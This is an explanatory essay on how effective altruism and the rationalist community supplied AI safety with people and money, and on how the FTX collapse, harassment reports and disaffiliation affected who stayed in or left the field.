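# Community Scandals, Disaffiliation and Exit from AI Safety Work

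## How effective altruism and the rationalist community came to supply AI safety with people

AI safety is technical research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. People in the field test models for dangerous abilities, study how they work internally, and advise governments on rules for the companies that build them. The number of people working full time on risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025, according to the guide *AI safety fieldbuilding* by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that began in effective altruism.

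Many people in AI safety came to the field through effective altruism (EA) or the rationalist community, two movements with wider interests than AI. Both are feeder communities, meaning that AI safety draws recruits, funding, contacts or housing from them. A series of scandals hit both movements from late 2022. Some members stopped identifying with them, some stopped taking part, and some changed jobs. People in and around the field disagree about how much AI safety work the field lost as a result.

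### The two communities

The rationalist community formed around the website LessWrong and a group of organisations in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its members want to reason well, and they worried about AI from early on, largely because of one writer, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago. Many prominent researchers credit his essays, and his long fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, with their decision to join the field, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. (Transformer is a news outlet on AI whose main funder is also the main funder of AI safety.)

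Universities were slower to take up AI safety. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about the danger in 2003, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell opened a research centre at Berkeley in 2016, but until quite recently most academics thought the subject "very fringe", as David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Transformer. A student who took it seriously in those years had few places to go except LessWrong, which became a place to publish as well as to talk. Researchers must win the trust of existing members to join its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, and the moderators say that doing alignment research for a living is not enough.

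Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) dates it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. The movement's first causes were malaria nets and deworming, and AI risk became a main cause during the following decade. In Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, recalled that his organisation began working on AI risk about ten years ago, when people found the subject much weirder than they do now. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the movement's main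 conferences and its online forum.

Most of effective altruism is still about work other than AI safety. CEA's head, Zachary Robinson, says in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis but that global health has received much more money for many years. Effective altruism still accounted for much of AI safety's funding, because for a long time hardly anyone else would pay for the work. Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that the overlapping communities have merged into one, which sustains itself through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Their claim is about shared ideas and habits, and they give no headcount. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, instead describes a field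 that now has its own recruitment routes and is becoming a separate movement.

### Recruits, grants, referrals, offices and houses

*The case for AI safety capacity building work* (Bergal, 2026) collects career histories from people whose work Bergal rates highly, which show how people entered the field through these communities. Ryan, who has co-led the research training programme MATS since late 2022, read Yudkowsky's fan fiction and LessWrong at school. He rediscovered AI safety through effective altruism around 2020 and helped run the EA group at the University of Queensland during a physics doctorate. He then took an online course, made two unsuccessful job applications, and took part in the MATS pilot. At a 2022 workshop in Berkeley he met several senior figures and many future colleagues. He sent a MATS organiser a document on how to improve the programme, and the organisers took him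 on.

Funding came from the same communities. Bergal works at Coefficient Giving, known until recently as Open Philanthropy. Her team, which tries to bring more people into work on global catastrophic risks, gave away over $150 million in 2025. Its grantees include MATS, CEA, 80,000 Hours and several university groups. The Future Fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX was a second large source for part of 2022.

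Referrals depended on personal acquaintance. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for a new team, told Transformer that taking on someone he already knew was "just so much easier" than checking a stranger. One of Bergal's cases, Max, went to the Bay Area in 2022 for a retreat he expected to last three days. Someone he met there offered him a teaching post at a machine learning bootcamp run by Redwood Research, a non-profit. He stayed six weeks, the post turned into an internship, and a contact from the internship offered him a job when he graduated.

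Shared offices made such meetings routine. Constellation, in Berkeley, houses several AI safety organisations along with individual researchers and visiting fellows, and LISA is a similar office in London. Home life often involved the same people. Transformer reports that researchers in EA and rationalist circles sometimes only live with, date and talk online to each other.

### What share of the field came this way

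The closest thing to a figure comes from two surveys by the field's largest funder. In 2023 its staff asked people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to do so, an open-ended question about the four most important influences on their career path. Sixty per cent named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. The table gives some of the answers from the 329 people Bergal counts.

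| Influence named | Respondents | Share | Community |
|---|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% | Not broken down |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% | Effective altruism |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 38 | 12% | Effective altruism |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% | Rationalist |
| MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% | Effective altruism |
| Lightcone, including LessWrong | 15 | 5% | Rationalist |
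| MATS (then SERI MATS) | 6 | 2% | AI safety training |

These percentages cannot be added up, since each person could name four things. They also don't measure membership, since someone may have read the 80,000 Hours website and never attended an EA event. The largest row is also the vaguest, as Bergal's case histories include some people who came in through a campus AI safety group and others who came in through an effective altruism group. The survey also covered catastrophic risks in general, including pandemics.

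An earlier survey, from autumn 2020, had at most 217 respondents per question. Rose reports in *Introduction & Takeaways* that 80,000 Hours, CEA, local and university EA groups, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the works of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer ranked highest on several measures. Groups at just four universities (Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard) received 40 to 55% of the credit respondents gave to EA groups. Rationalist-leaning sources drew complaints more often than the others, though some still scored well overall.

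*Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) is even less useful as a census, because Open Philanthropy invited mostly people whom its staff or advisers knew and thought promising. As one would expect from that method, the respondents were far more engaged with effective altruism than those who answered the movement's general survey. Concluding from such a group that the field came out of EA would be circular. The two surveys support a weaker claim, that up to 2023 the feeder communities were a major way into the work, and probably the main one for the people whom the largest funder knew about. They do not show what share of everyone in AI safety came through these communities.

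### When friend, landlord, funder and employer are the same people

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit research group. As part of the arrangement, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board. At the end of its write-up, Open Philanthropy (2017) disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also its technical advisers. It also disclosed that both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

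Members of this circle have stayed closely connected. Dario Amodei now runs the AI company Anthropic, Daniela Amodei is its president, and her husband, Karnofsky, works there too, eNCA reports. Open Philanthropy's conflict-of-interest rules describe its grant investigators as often closely tied to other funders and grantees in their area, and put them through an extra layer of disclosure and review. According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing such ties in August 2017, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees, but its decision-makers continued to consider them before each grant.

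Rules of this kind deal with favouritism but do little for someone who has less power in several overlapping relationships. Suppose a researcher of 24 rents a room from a senior colleague, works in an office where that colleague helps decide who gets a desk, and depends on a grant from the colleague's close friend. If the colleague harasses her, a complaint puts her home, her desk, her next grant and the friendship at risk. Even if she expects no retaliation, not knowing who would hear of the complaint could deter her from making it. Money problems spread through the same relationships. When a large funder fails, the friends and housemates who could have helped a grantee may have lost their income in the same week.

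Other professions have some of this. Transformer points out that academics date each other so often that they have a name for the trouble couples have in finding two jobs at one university. But a physicist who falls out with a department can apply to many others, whereas AI safety for years had only a handful of funders and a few buildings in a few cities. People also entered young. The average respondent to the 2020 survey had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at 20, so some of them found their career, friends and first home away from university through the same community. The close ties that took Max from a three-day retreat to a job also make it risky to complain.

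### The crises

Four events recur in accounts of people leaving.

- November 2022: FTX went bankrupt, which ended the Future Fund and with it much of the money that its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had committed to effective altruist causes, AI safety among them.
- February 2023: TIME magazine published accounts of sexual harassment from several women at gatherings with ties to effective altruism, which a writer who counted herself part of the movement called horrifying in Future Perfect's *Why effective altruism struggles on sexual misconduct* (2023).
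- November 2023: OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was back within days, and many commentators blamed effective altruism, to which some board members had ties.
- February 2026: Fran (2026), in *CEA's response to sexual harassment*, described harassment she experienced while working at CEA and the way the organisation dealt with it.

### Five things that "leaving" can mean

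Someone who says a friend "left EA over FTX" may mean any of several things, with very different consequences for AI safety. The people in the examples below are invented.

| Step | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping the name (disaffiliation) | Ceasing to identify publicly with a community, whatever one goes on doing | Priya deletes "effective altruist" from her profile and goes to the same meetup on Thursday. |
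| Leaving the community | Giving up its events, forums, projects and social life | Tom moves out of the group house and skips every conference, but keeps his job testing models. |
| Leaving an employer | Resigning from one organisation, with or without another post to go to | Mei quits an AI company over its safety record and joins a government institute to do similar work. |
| Exit from the field | Stopping AI safety work altogether | Daniel gives up alignment research and writes software for a bank. |
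| Non-entry | Being put off before starting, by someone who would otherwise have taken up the work | Sara reads about the harassment reports in her final year and chooses a doctorate in climate modelling. |

People usually leave a community by degrees. Someone who attends fewer events, posts less or donates less is disengaging, and may remain at that stage for years. Steps toward leaving can also combine in any order. A person might lose touch with the people who pass on job openings, then drift out of the field two years later without ever having decided to.

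Only exit and non-entry take a person's work away from AI safety outright. Priya's step takes no work from the field directly, and Mei's may even help it if the institute uses her better. The steps that matter most are the hardest to observe. A resignation shows up in a career record, and a public figure who disowns a label usually does so to a journalist, but Daniel may simply stop answering surveys. That produces non-response bias, the error that arises when people who do not answer differ from those who do, and it affects any survey of a community that some members have already left. The 2023 career survey has the same weakness, since it came after the FTX collapse and asked people who were working on catastrophic risks or still seemed likely to.

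Sara is even harder to find because she was never on anyone's list. Rose concedes that the 2020 data consist mainly of success stories and include very little about people who gave up or never started. 80,000 Hours thinks it is "pretty rare" for someone to give up on AI safety after one bad impression, but grants that such people are hard to survey. It adds in the same guide that the most capable newcomers may be the easiest to discourage, since they tend to have high standards and good alternatives.

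## Three views of what the scandals did to AI safety

In early 2023, about ten members of the effective altruism movement wrote in *Doing EA Better* that a sizeable portion of the movement had become disillusioned, or at least much more critical, because of recent events that included the FTX collapse and a scandal over an old email by Nick Bostrom. Hardly anyone disputes the disillusionment, but people disagree about what the disillusioned members did next and whether AI safety was worse off as a result.

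Some think the field lost people it needed. Others think most of those who left stopped using the name but kept doing the work. A third group thinks people were right to keep their distance, because the communities had done harm and some of the work they supported may have too.

### The scandals cost the field people

This argument rests on how people learned the work. Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that runs LessWrong, wrote in a late 2024 fundraising appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, that those who end up contributing to LessWrong usually spend three or four years after first reading it meeting people, talking to friends and getting a grip on the ideas. A woman who stops going to events in the first of those years because someone there harassed her loses that learning as well as a social life, and a student who hears about the harassment and never goes misses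 the same learning.

Working in a shared office also seems to have mattered. Lightcone ran shared offices in Berkeley until March 2023. In the comments on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, a participant in SERI MATS (now MATS) who had worked there over a summer estimated that they had learned more than three times as fast by being around other alignment researchers.

In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023), Ben Pace, who helped run the offices, described how Lightcone decided whom to admit. It invited people whose work on existential risk its staff respected, and people in good standing in effective altruism, for instance because their research was widely read or a major funder backed them. It excluded people whom many others would find repellent or frightening, and people it thought had broken important norms, for example by lying or committing sexual assault.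 Pace wrote that good standing had dominated his choices over the previous 12 months. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, admitted giving in to social pressure to exclude interesting people who were slightly awkward, and said this was probably "a terrible mistake".

Newcomers have the most to lose under such a system, because an established researcher who quarrels with the community still has a job, publications and contacts. For a woman with a complaint, the rule against people who had committed sexual assault was a protection only if the staff heard her account and believed it. (A later section takes up what women researchers have said about this.)

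This evidence shows how much people stood to lose by leaving, but not that they left. Dependence can also keep people in the field and keep them quiet, so the same facts could explain a field in which people stayed and some were treated badly.

People could also enter the field with little personal contact. By Lightcone's account, a newcomer in 2017 either could not learn AI alignment from public writing or needed more than 200 hours to do it, but by 2020 could get a workable start with 20 to 30 hours of reading. The appeal quotes the researcher John Wentworth, who would not be surprised if most of the people who entered alignment between April 2022 and April 2023 did so mainly because of a single post by Eliezer Yudkowsky. That post could persuade a reader in another city who knew nothing about group houses in Berkeley, though reading it would not get them an introduction to an employer.

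People in the field disagree about whether the Bay Area community controlled access to it. On the EA Forum, a researcher who had done a doctorate at Berkeley and disliked the local effective altruists said they had long been the only option for people concerned with AI risk. Another commenter had met many AI safety scientists with no link to the movement, and thought outsiders overlooked them because they published no open letters and had no billionaire donors. If that commenter is right, the scandals could have driven many people out of the communities while the field lost only a modest share of its workforce.

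### People dropped the name and kept the work

Matt Reardon's essay *The Soul of EA is in Trouble* describes people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. He writes that this shift feels like "a tidal wave" to people who know the movement well. In his summary, these people think effective altruism pointed them to the right problem and they can now work on it without the movement.

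In Reardon's fictionalised example, a local effective altruism group has changed to a neutral name but kept its causes, and holds a retreat for about 25 people. Three or four are vegetarian, where he would have expected about 70% before 2023. Someone gives a short talk on earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. Most of the audience nod politely, a few ask beginners' questions, and a few are mildly offended. Almost all the rest of the retreat is about technical AI safety and AI policy. His real example is 80,000 Hours, which used to compare causes for its readers and has now turned its strategy to AI.

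People who stopped calling themselves effective altruists have a good case, and Reardon grants much of it. A label brings unwanted associations, and someone who wants to build a broad alliance on AI policy has no duty to explain the history of a small philosophical movement at every meeting. One commenter on the EA Forum guessed that the label doesn't benefit the typical established AI safety researcher, so anyone with serious reservations has no reason to use it. On this view, people dropped the label because the scandals had made it a disadvantage. Some AI companies now also deny any tie to the movement.

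Reardon still regrets the change. He thinks disparaging effective altruism damages the ideas about AI risk that came out of it, since intelligent outsiders will connect the two anyway. He worries more that people will forget why they took up the work. He sees organisations choosing milder, more conventional questions to win credibility, planning to use their influence on catastrophic risks later. He compares them to a young idealist who enters politics and compromises until no ideals are left to act on. Several times he has met people who had completed a course by BlueDot, which trains newcomers to AI safety, but who did not seem to know that anyone worried about human extinction.

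A commenter described three ways this could go wrong. An organisation might keep gathering influence and never think it was time to use it. Its values might shift a little with each compromise or outside hire, until the staff who cared most about extinction left. Or its people might keep seeking status, but in a new circle that gives none for reducing extinction risk. Reardon replied that all three were happening and made each other worse.

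His evidence comes from people who still attend retreats and still work on AI, so it leaves out anyone who gave up the work. He also gives several causes for the change, including the wish to cut ties with the past after FTX, the speed of AI progress, and a wish to be honest that the movement's organisers had long counted AI careers as their main success. Someone who dropped the name for either of the last two reasons might have done so even if FTX had never existed.

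He does not think the movement has reached a crisis, and he trusts effective altruists to manage these compromises better than most people would. In a later essay, Reardon announced a project to revive in-person effective altruism communities and advertised for a co-founder.

### Distance was the right response

Other people left, or tried to, because they came to doubt that the communities were good for the world. Habryka and Pace published the fullest record of such a decision when Lightcone closed its Berkeley offices.

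Lightcone opened its offices in August 2021 for people working on existential risk, effective altruism or rationality. Its staff rented space from WeWork to find out whether anyone wanted an office, and had it running within three weeks. Over the next year and a half, about 500 to 600 people used it, including guests and partygoers, and more than 100 had more or less permanent access. Three organisations (FAR, AI Impacts and Encultured) had their main office there. SERI MATS participants came for two and a half months at a time.

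Rent was $70,000 a month, food and drink about $35,000, and contractors about $5,000. Staff time added $75,000 a year, bringing the total to roughly $1.4 million a year. Lightcone also rented a second floor for five or six months, and it later put the total closer to $3 million. Pace did not think the expense had much to do with the closure, and expected that Open Philanthropy would have kept paying.

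On 26 January 2023, less than three months after FTX went bankrupt, Pace told the users that the offices would close in March. He had spent about 45 minutes with each of the heads of the three organisations and 13 other people, and believed the date left enough time to finish the SERI MATS mentorships. Lightcone had planned to move everyone to the Rose Garden Inn, a run-down hotel it had bought in Berkeley. It dropped that plan to reconsider its relationship to the whole overlapping world of effective altruism, rationality and AI alignment, which Habryka and Pace call the "ecosystem".

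The offices had made sense to Habryka as long as he thought this ecosystem was roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems, because then the best thing to do was to give it more resources and fix its faults. His trust had been falling for a while, and the FTX collapse lowered it a good deal further. He now thought it likely enough that he was doing harm that he could not justify the effort. He thought FTX mostly fitted a general pattern of people being loose with the truth and excusing aggressive plans by their expected good results.

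Habryka also accused people worried about AI of helping to bring dangerous AI closer. He thought the communities had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Safety researchers had also worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback as a way to make models behave well. In this method, people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Habryka guessed that this research had also removed an obstacle to selling AI, and so caused a huge rise in investment and perhaps a race between Microsoft and Google. He thought Anthropic's plan depended on trust in its leaders, and he felt only slightly better able to judge their character than he had been with the leaders of FTX.

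He had written much of this down in October 2022, a month before FTX failed. His list includes a doubt about his own motives. He suspected that part of what he felt was ordinary unhappiness at his social world becoming more professional, which often leads people to invent elaborate reasons for preferring the old days.

Many of Pace's reasons would apply to any office. Running two sites took too much of a small team's attention. The office was hard to experiment with because once people had desks, they mostly needed to be left alone. Users had not invested much in each other, and he could name few new projects started there by people who didn't already have a long history together.

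But he had complaints about the ecosystem too. He thought its resources were going to projects that did not share his values, including FTX, OpenAI, Anthropic, CEA and William MacAskill's career as a public intellectual, while organisations he valued more had closed or gone without support. More newcomers seemed to want an interesting, well-paid job among pleasant people. One office user told him it was often impossible to tell whether a newcomer was curious about some research or trying to work out how the rewards were handed out. He also thought the alignment field had little innovation and bad politics.

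Pace and Habryka saw different problems with continuing. Pace wrote in the comments that for most of the period, even in the last six months, he had thought the ecosystem worth supporting. He wanted to stop mainly because Lightcone could do something better with its time. Habryka, as Pace understood him, questioned whether their help made the world better at all, which is a much stronger reason to stop.

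Neither of them gave sexual misconduct as a reason. TIME's article came out the month after the announcement.

### Replies to Habryka and Pace

One LessWrong reader thought it strange to bury the possibility that the two communities were "incredibly net negative" in a post about closing offices. A member of the team answered that they were still working out what they thought. Another reader asked why Lightcone couldn't simply pick better people. Pace replied that the offices were meant to support the effective altruism community, and that Lightcone had no right to decide alone who belonged to it. He had often gone out of his way to welcome people from poorly connected countries or organisations, even when their work did not excite him.

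Readers also argued over the harm done by the research. Habryka had written that a substantial fraction of alignment researchers mainly wanted to make the subject look respectable. One commenter put the figure at 10 to 20% of the field. Rohin Shah of DeepMind agreed that a good part of his own work had that aim and defended it as worthwhile, but he thought it wild to describe all of DeepMind's safety work that way. A third commenter suspected that they were counting different people, since "the field" could include or exclude Anthropic staff who build more capable models and have little to do with the safety community.

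The size of the effect on AI progress was equally uncertain. Habryka gave about a 3% chance that people near the rationalist community had brought advanced AI forward by more than a decade, while another commenter estimated around five years on average. Both figures are guesses about how AI would have developed if the communities had never existed. One reader who had become much more optimistic about AI risk drew the opposite conclusion from Habryka's argument, saying that if alignment is easier than Habryka feared, then his own influence on AI had been large and good.

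On the EA Forum, a philosopher who had been at Oxford in the movement's early days argued that Pace was inconsistent. Pace had listed MacAskill and CEA among the projects he no longer wanted to help, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute among those he missed. But MacAskill and CEA had done a lot for global health and farm animals, and if spreading worry about AI had mainly sped up AI development, the two institutes deserved a large share of the blame.

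I think Habryka's two charges need separate evidence. Dishonesty at FTX is not evidence that research on human feedback did harm, and any harm the research did would have been the same if the researchers had never met an effective altruist. Leaving the community addresses the charge of dishonesty, but only changing the research would address the charge of harm.

The closure may also have changed less than the argument for it suggests. One commenter understood that within a few weeks the organisations in the building had raised money for a new office from Lightcone's funders.

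### What Lightcone did next

Lightcone continued to bring these people together. It had bought the hotel for $16.5 million, spent about $6 million renovating it and named it Lighthaven. *The Lighthaven campus is open for bookings* advertised seven buildings to a wide variety of clients, with lower prices for projects that Lightcone thought were good for the world.

In September 2023 Habryka discussed his doubts with a friend, kave, in *Navigating an ecosystem that might or might not be bad*. He wished he could ignore the ecosystem and act on the world directly, but too much of what he built depended on it. kave thought Habryka should build good things anyway, partly because a community consists of what its members do and he could improve it by example. Habryka was not convinced, because he built platforms whose value depended on how other people used them. If LessWrong turned into a recruiting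 ground for AI companies, his efforts would have backfired.

Early in 2025, a reader asked how Lighthaven, a grander venue that Lightcone now treated as a priority, differed from offices that might have been harmful in 2023. The reply was that Lighthaven charged most of its users, which made people less inclined to flatter their hosts, and that it mainly held events and had 10 to 20 permanent residents, while the offices had had over 100. Lightcone also now chose whom to support more carefully and drew in more outsiders, according to the reply. A critic on the EA Forum objected that Lighthaven had hosted an event where Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke.

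Habryka closed his EA Forum account in 2025. He wrote that a closed group of leaders with little history of intellectual work now largely determined what the movement was, and that he no longer saw how arguing on the forum could change anything. Lightcone continued its AI safety work that year, building the website for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how advanced AI might develop. Habryka had broken with effective altruism, but he remained in AI safety and at the centre of the rationalist community.

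### Holly Elmore and the AI companies

Holly Elmore, who had worked at the effective altruist research organisation Rethink Priorities, broke with the movement more angrily. She left to campaign with PauseAI, which wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI. In a farewell post on the EA Forum, she called the movement's members complicit in building a technology that might end the world. She said she would no longer go to parties where she had to be polite to people from AI companies, or be friends with anyone who worked at one, but she offered to help any who wanted to leave.

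Elmore objected to effective altruists' friendships and careers at AI companies, which many in the movement considered a respectable way to make AI safer. She would have had the same complaint without the FTX fraud or the harassment. She therefore counts as someone who left effective altruism, but not as someone who left because of the scandals. She also stayed in AI safety, unless the definition excludes campaigning.

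Several readers thought she was dismissing her allies. One had given $30,000 to PauseAI, partly because of her earlier posts. Another cited a survey in which 5% of EA Forum users wanted to accelerate AI in a safe American laboratory, while 39% wanted an immediate pause or a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work). A third reader replied that these figures were irrelevant, because she was accusing people who already believed the companies might kill everyone but stayed friendly with them or took salaries from them.

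In a second post, Elmore challenged members who said her description did not fit them. She argued that people who benefit from a shared name must accept some responsibility for what its leaders do with it, and that they can keep their friends and conversations without the name. A reader who admired the movement's work on global development was puzzled about what "leaving" would involve. To this reader, the name meant a commitment to finding the best ways to help others, and using it had never made anyone accountable for AI companies.

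### Four questions that divide the three views

| Question | "The scandals cost the field people" | "People kept the work" | "Distance was right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did those who left the communities stop the work? | Many did, and others never started | Mostly not | Not necessarily: Habryka and Elmore continued |
| Was scandal the cause? | Yes, directly or through lost contacts | In part, along with AI progress and the search for allies | FTX strengthened older doubts; Elmore's reason was the AI companies |
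| Were they replaced? | Not easily, since training takes years of personal contact | Yes, though often by people with other motives | Growth was part of the problem, if it brought in careerists |
| Was their going a loss? | Yes | To effective altruism, and perhaps to the field's sense of purpose | Not where the work sped up dangerous AI |

Career records can help show whether people stopped working on AI safety. Why they stopped is harder to establish, because people leave for several reasons at once and may give the most presentable one. Habryka's list from October 2022 is unusual because it shows what someone thought before the scandal broke.

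Headcounts can partly show whether the field replaced the people who left, but a field can double in size and still lack a particular person's judgement, or the women who would have joined it. Deciding whether a departure was a loss also requires a view on whether the work was any good. If Habryka was right about human feedback, the field should have wanted to lose some of the researchers it was proudest to keep.

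## The FTX collapse: people who lost funding and people who lost trust

FTX was an exchange where customers traded and stored cryptocurrency. It stole $8 billion to $10 billion from them between 2019 and 2022, according to *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* by Elizabeth, a freelance researcher who had taken two grants from FTX's charity. Prosecutors accused the founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of using customers' money to cover losses at his hedge fund, Alameda Research. He is serving a 25-year sentence for fraud. He lost his appeal in June 2026, the same week he applied for a presidential pardon (ABC News, *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case*, 2026).

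Sam Bankman-Fried's ties to effective altruism were close and public. Several FTX executives belonged to the movement, and the company ran advertisements about his plan to spend his wealth on good causes. He was the main funder of the FTX Future Fund, a charity meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Nick Beckstead ran the fund and William MacAskill advised it. Fortune (2022) reported in the week of the collapse that both men also advised Longview, a grantmaker that had received $15 million from the fund.

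### What the Future Fund paid for

The fund opened in late February 2022 and aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, according to the Future Fund's update that month. Work on AI accounted for 76 of them and about $20 million, or 15% of the money. Effective altruism itself received more ($34 million), as did work on pandemics and recovery from catastrophe ($30 million). *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* puts the fund's AI safety grants at about $32 million by August. At that pace, the fund would have given more to AI safety in a year than Open Philanthropy gave in 2023.

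The fund's AI grants to institutions included $5 million to Ought, which was building a research assistant based on a language model, and $1.5 million to Cornell for the mathematician Lionel Levine's group to work on alignment theory. But 60 of the 76 AI grants came through "regranting", in which the fund gave more than 100 people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each to spend on projects they thought promising. Staff checked each proposal for possible harm and conflicts of interest, usually within 72 hours.

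Regranting was good at reaching people early in their careers. Andi Peng received $42,600 for salary and computing costs in alignment research, and Thomas Kwa received $37,500 for AI safety research. The fund made more than 30 such grants for training or career changes, the smallest for $1,450. It also gave more than 20 university students between $3,000 and $20,000 each for summer research, mostly on AI safety. Losing a grant would put someone living on $40,000 from a single funder out of work, while a university department can usually survive the loss.

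According to Fortune (2022), the fund's team resigned on 10 November 2022. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Beckstead, MacAskill and three colleagues wrote that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the business behind the fund. They expected the fund to be unable to honour many of its grants.

### Demands for the money back

People who had already received their grants might have to return them. Under US bankruptcy law, a failed company's estate can try to recover payments the company made before it failed, a process called a clawback. Payments made in the 90 days before bankruptcy are the easiest to recover, and the estate had two years to bring claims. In February 2023, FTX asked people who had received its money to return it by the end of the month and threatened legal action against those who did not, though it did not mention the Future Fund.

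*Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) cites a lawyer who said that about a dozen people with grants of between $100,000 and $2 million had contacted him. None of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand for repayment, and many planned to wait. One American student with a grant of more than $150,000 was trying to give it back.

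The estate did pursue larger recipients. It looked into $6.5 million paid to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, according to Cointelegraph's *FTX probes $6.5M in payments to AI safety group amid clawback crusade*. It also settled with Effective Ventures, then the legal home of CEA and 80,000 Hours. A commenter under *habryka's Quick takes* cited a passage in the court papers that described lawsuits against many smaller grantees as uneconomical.

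For two years after the collapse, grantees with unspent grant money could not be certain of keeping it. The deadline for new claims passed in November 2024, except for people the estate had already sued or who had agreed to extend it, as Molly explained in *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*. A grantee in New Zealand replied that the limit there was six years, but doubted that anyone would hire local lawyers over a small sum.

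### People whose grants disappeared

Korbinian Kettnaker started a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022. The Future Fund had approved $158,000 for his fees and living costs, and he expected the money before his first bill at the end of term. His college gave him until 31 January to find other funding. He found none, asked the university to hold his place for the rest of the academic year, and left on 1 February. Howcroft's report does not suggest that he had lost interest in the subject or fallen out with anyone.

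Markus, a web developer, described a similar loss within days of the collapse in *How the FTX crash damaged the Altruistic Agency*. He had spent the first half of 2022 giving free technical help to about 45 organisations and individuals in effective altruism, including some that worked on existential risk, and estimated that this saved the organisations at least 900 hours. A regrantor encouraged him to apply for money to hire a developer and a director of operations, and he arranged a move from Amsterdam to Brussels around the plan. On 9 November he learned that payments had stopped. The grant would have paid the salary he needed for residence in Belgium. He went straight back to fundraising and asked readers to put him in touch with donors.

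Elizabeth knew a woman who had quit her job and moved to another country expecting FTX's money to continue. After the collapse, the woman had to move home and start again.

These people lost work or study because of money, but none is a clear case of someone leaving AI safety. Kettnaker's subject was only near the field, Markus supported other people's projects, and Elizabeth does not give her acquaintance's profession. The best sign that AI safety researchers faced the same choice is that Open Philanthropy paid $753,162 towards career transitions for individual Future Fund grantees. Its page does not give the number of recipients or the work they moved into.

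### How far other funders filled the gap

In response to the collapse, Open Philanthropy paused most of its own grants for work on the long-term future, though it honoured existing commitments and still considered urgent requests. It then invited applications from Future Fund grantees in AI risk, biosecurity and community building, including people who had never received their money and people who wanted to set aside what they had received for FTX's creditors. It warned applicants not to assume that it would fund them.

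*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates how much the main philanthropic funders gave to AI safety in the next two years.

| Funder | Typical (median) AI safety grant | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $257,000 | $46 million | $63.6 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (mainly Jaan Tallinn's money) | $100,000 | $30 million | $13.2 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $25,000 | $4.3 million | $4 million |

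Together the three gave about $80 million in each year. Funding from all sources in 2024 was an estimated $111 million, including about $23 million from the US National Science Foundation, OpenAI and a fund set up by several AI companies. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $34 million, about 86% of it ($29 million) to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. An established organisation that lost a Future Fund grant therefore had other places to apply.

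Individuals had fewer alternative sources of funding. The Long-Term Future Fund was the obvious substitute for a regrantor, since it specialised in small grants for training, career changes and independent research. But it had less money and raised its standard at the end of 2022. The Long-Term Future Fund (2023) calculated that it would have refused 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year under the new standard. In September 2023 one of its managers still reported a shortfall of $450,000 a month, according to *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (2023). FTX was only part of the reason, because the fund was also trying to depend less on Open Philanthropy, which had supplied about 45% of its money in 2022.

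The field as a whole recovered much of the money it had lost, but a beginner who needed $30,000 for six months probably had more trouble finding it than before the collapse. Some beginners would have found salaried jobs in AI safety instead, and others would have returned to their previous work or studies.

### People who lost trust

Elizabeth had received $33,000 in the summer of 2022 to find or train research analysts, and had spent about four-fifths of it when the fraud was exposed. Her payments fell outside the 90-day period, and by the end of 2024 nobody had a legal claim on the rest. Everyone she knew was keeping their money. She decided she could not keep hers, because she believed that even a thief who steals for a good cause should not get the projects he wanted. She emailed the estate for months without an answer, then announced that she would give the money to Feeding America,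 a food charity, because FTX had never shown much interest in poverty in the United States.

She still considered AI risk worth preventing and did not present her decision as a break with AI safety. She thought the decision had been easy for her because she was a freelancer with savings and other clients, and could drop a project overnight. She did not think people should ruin their lives to repay a grant.

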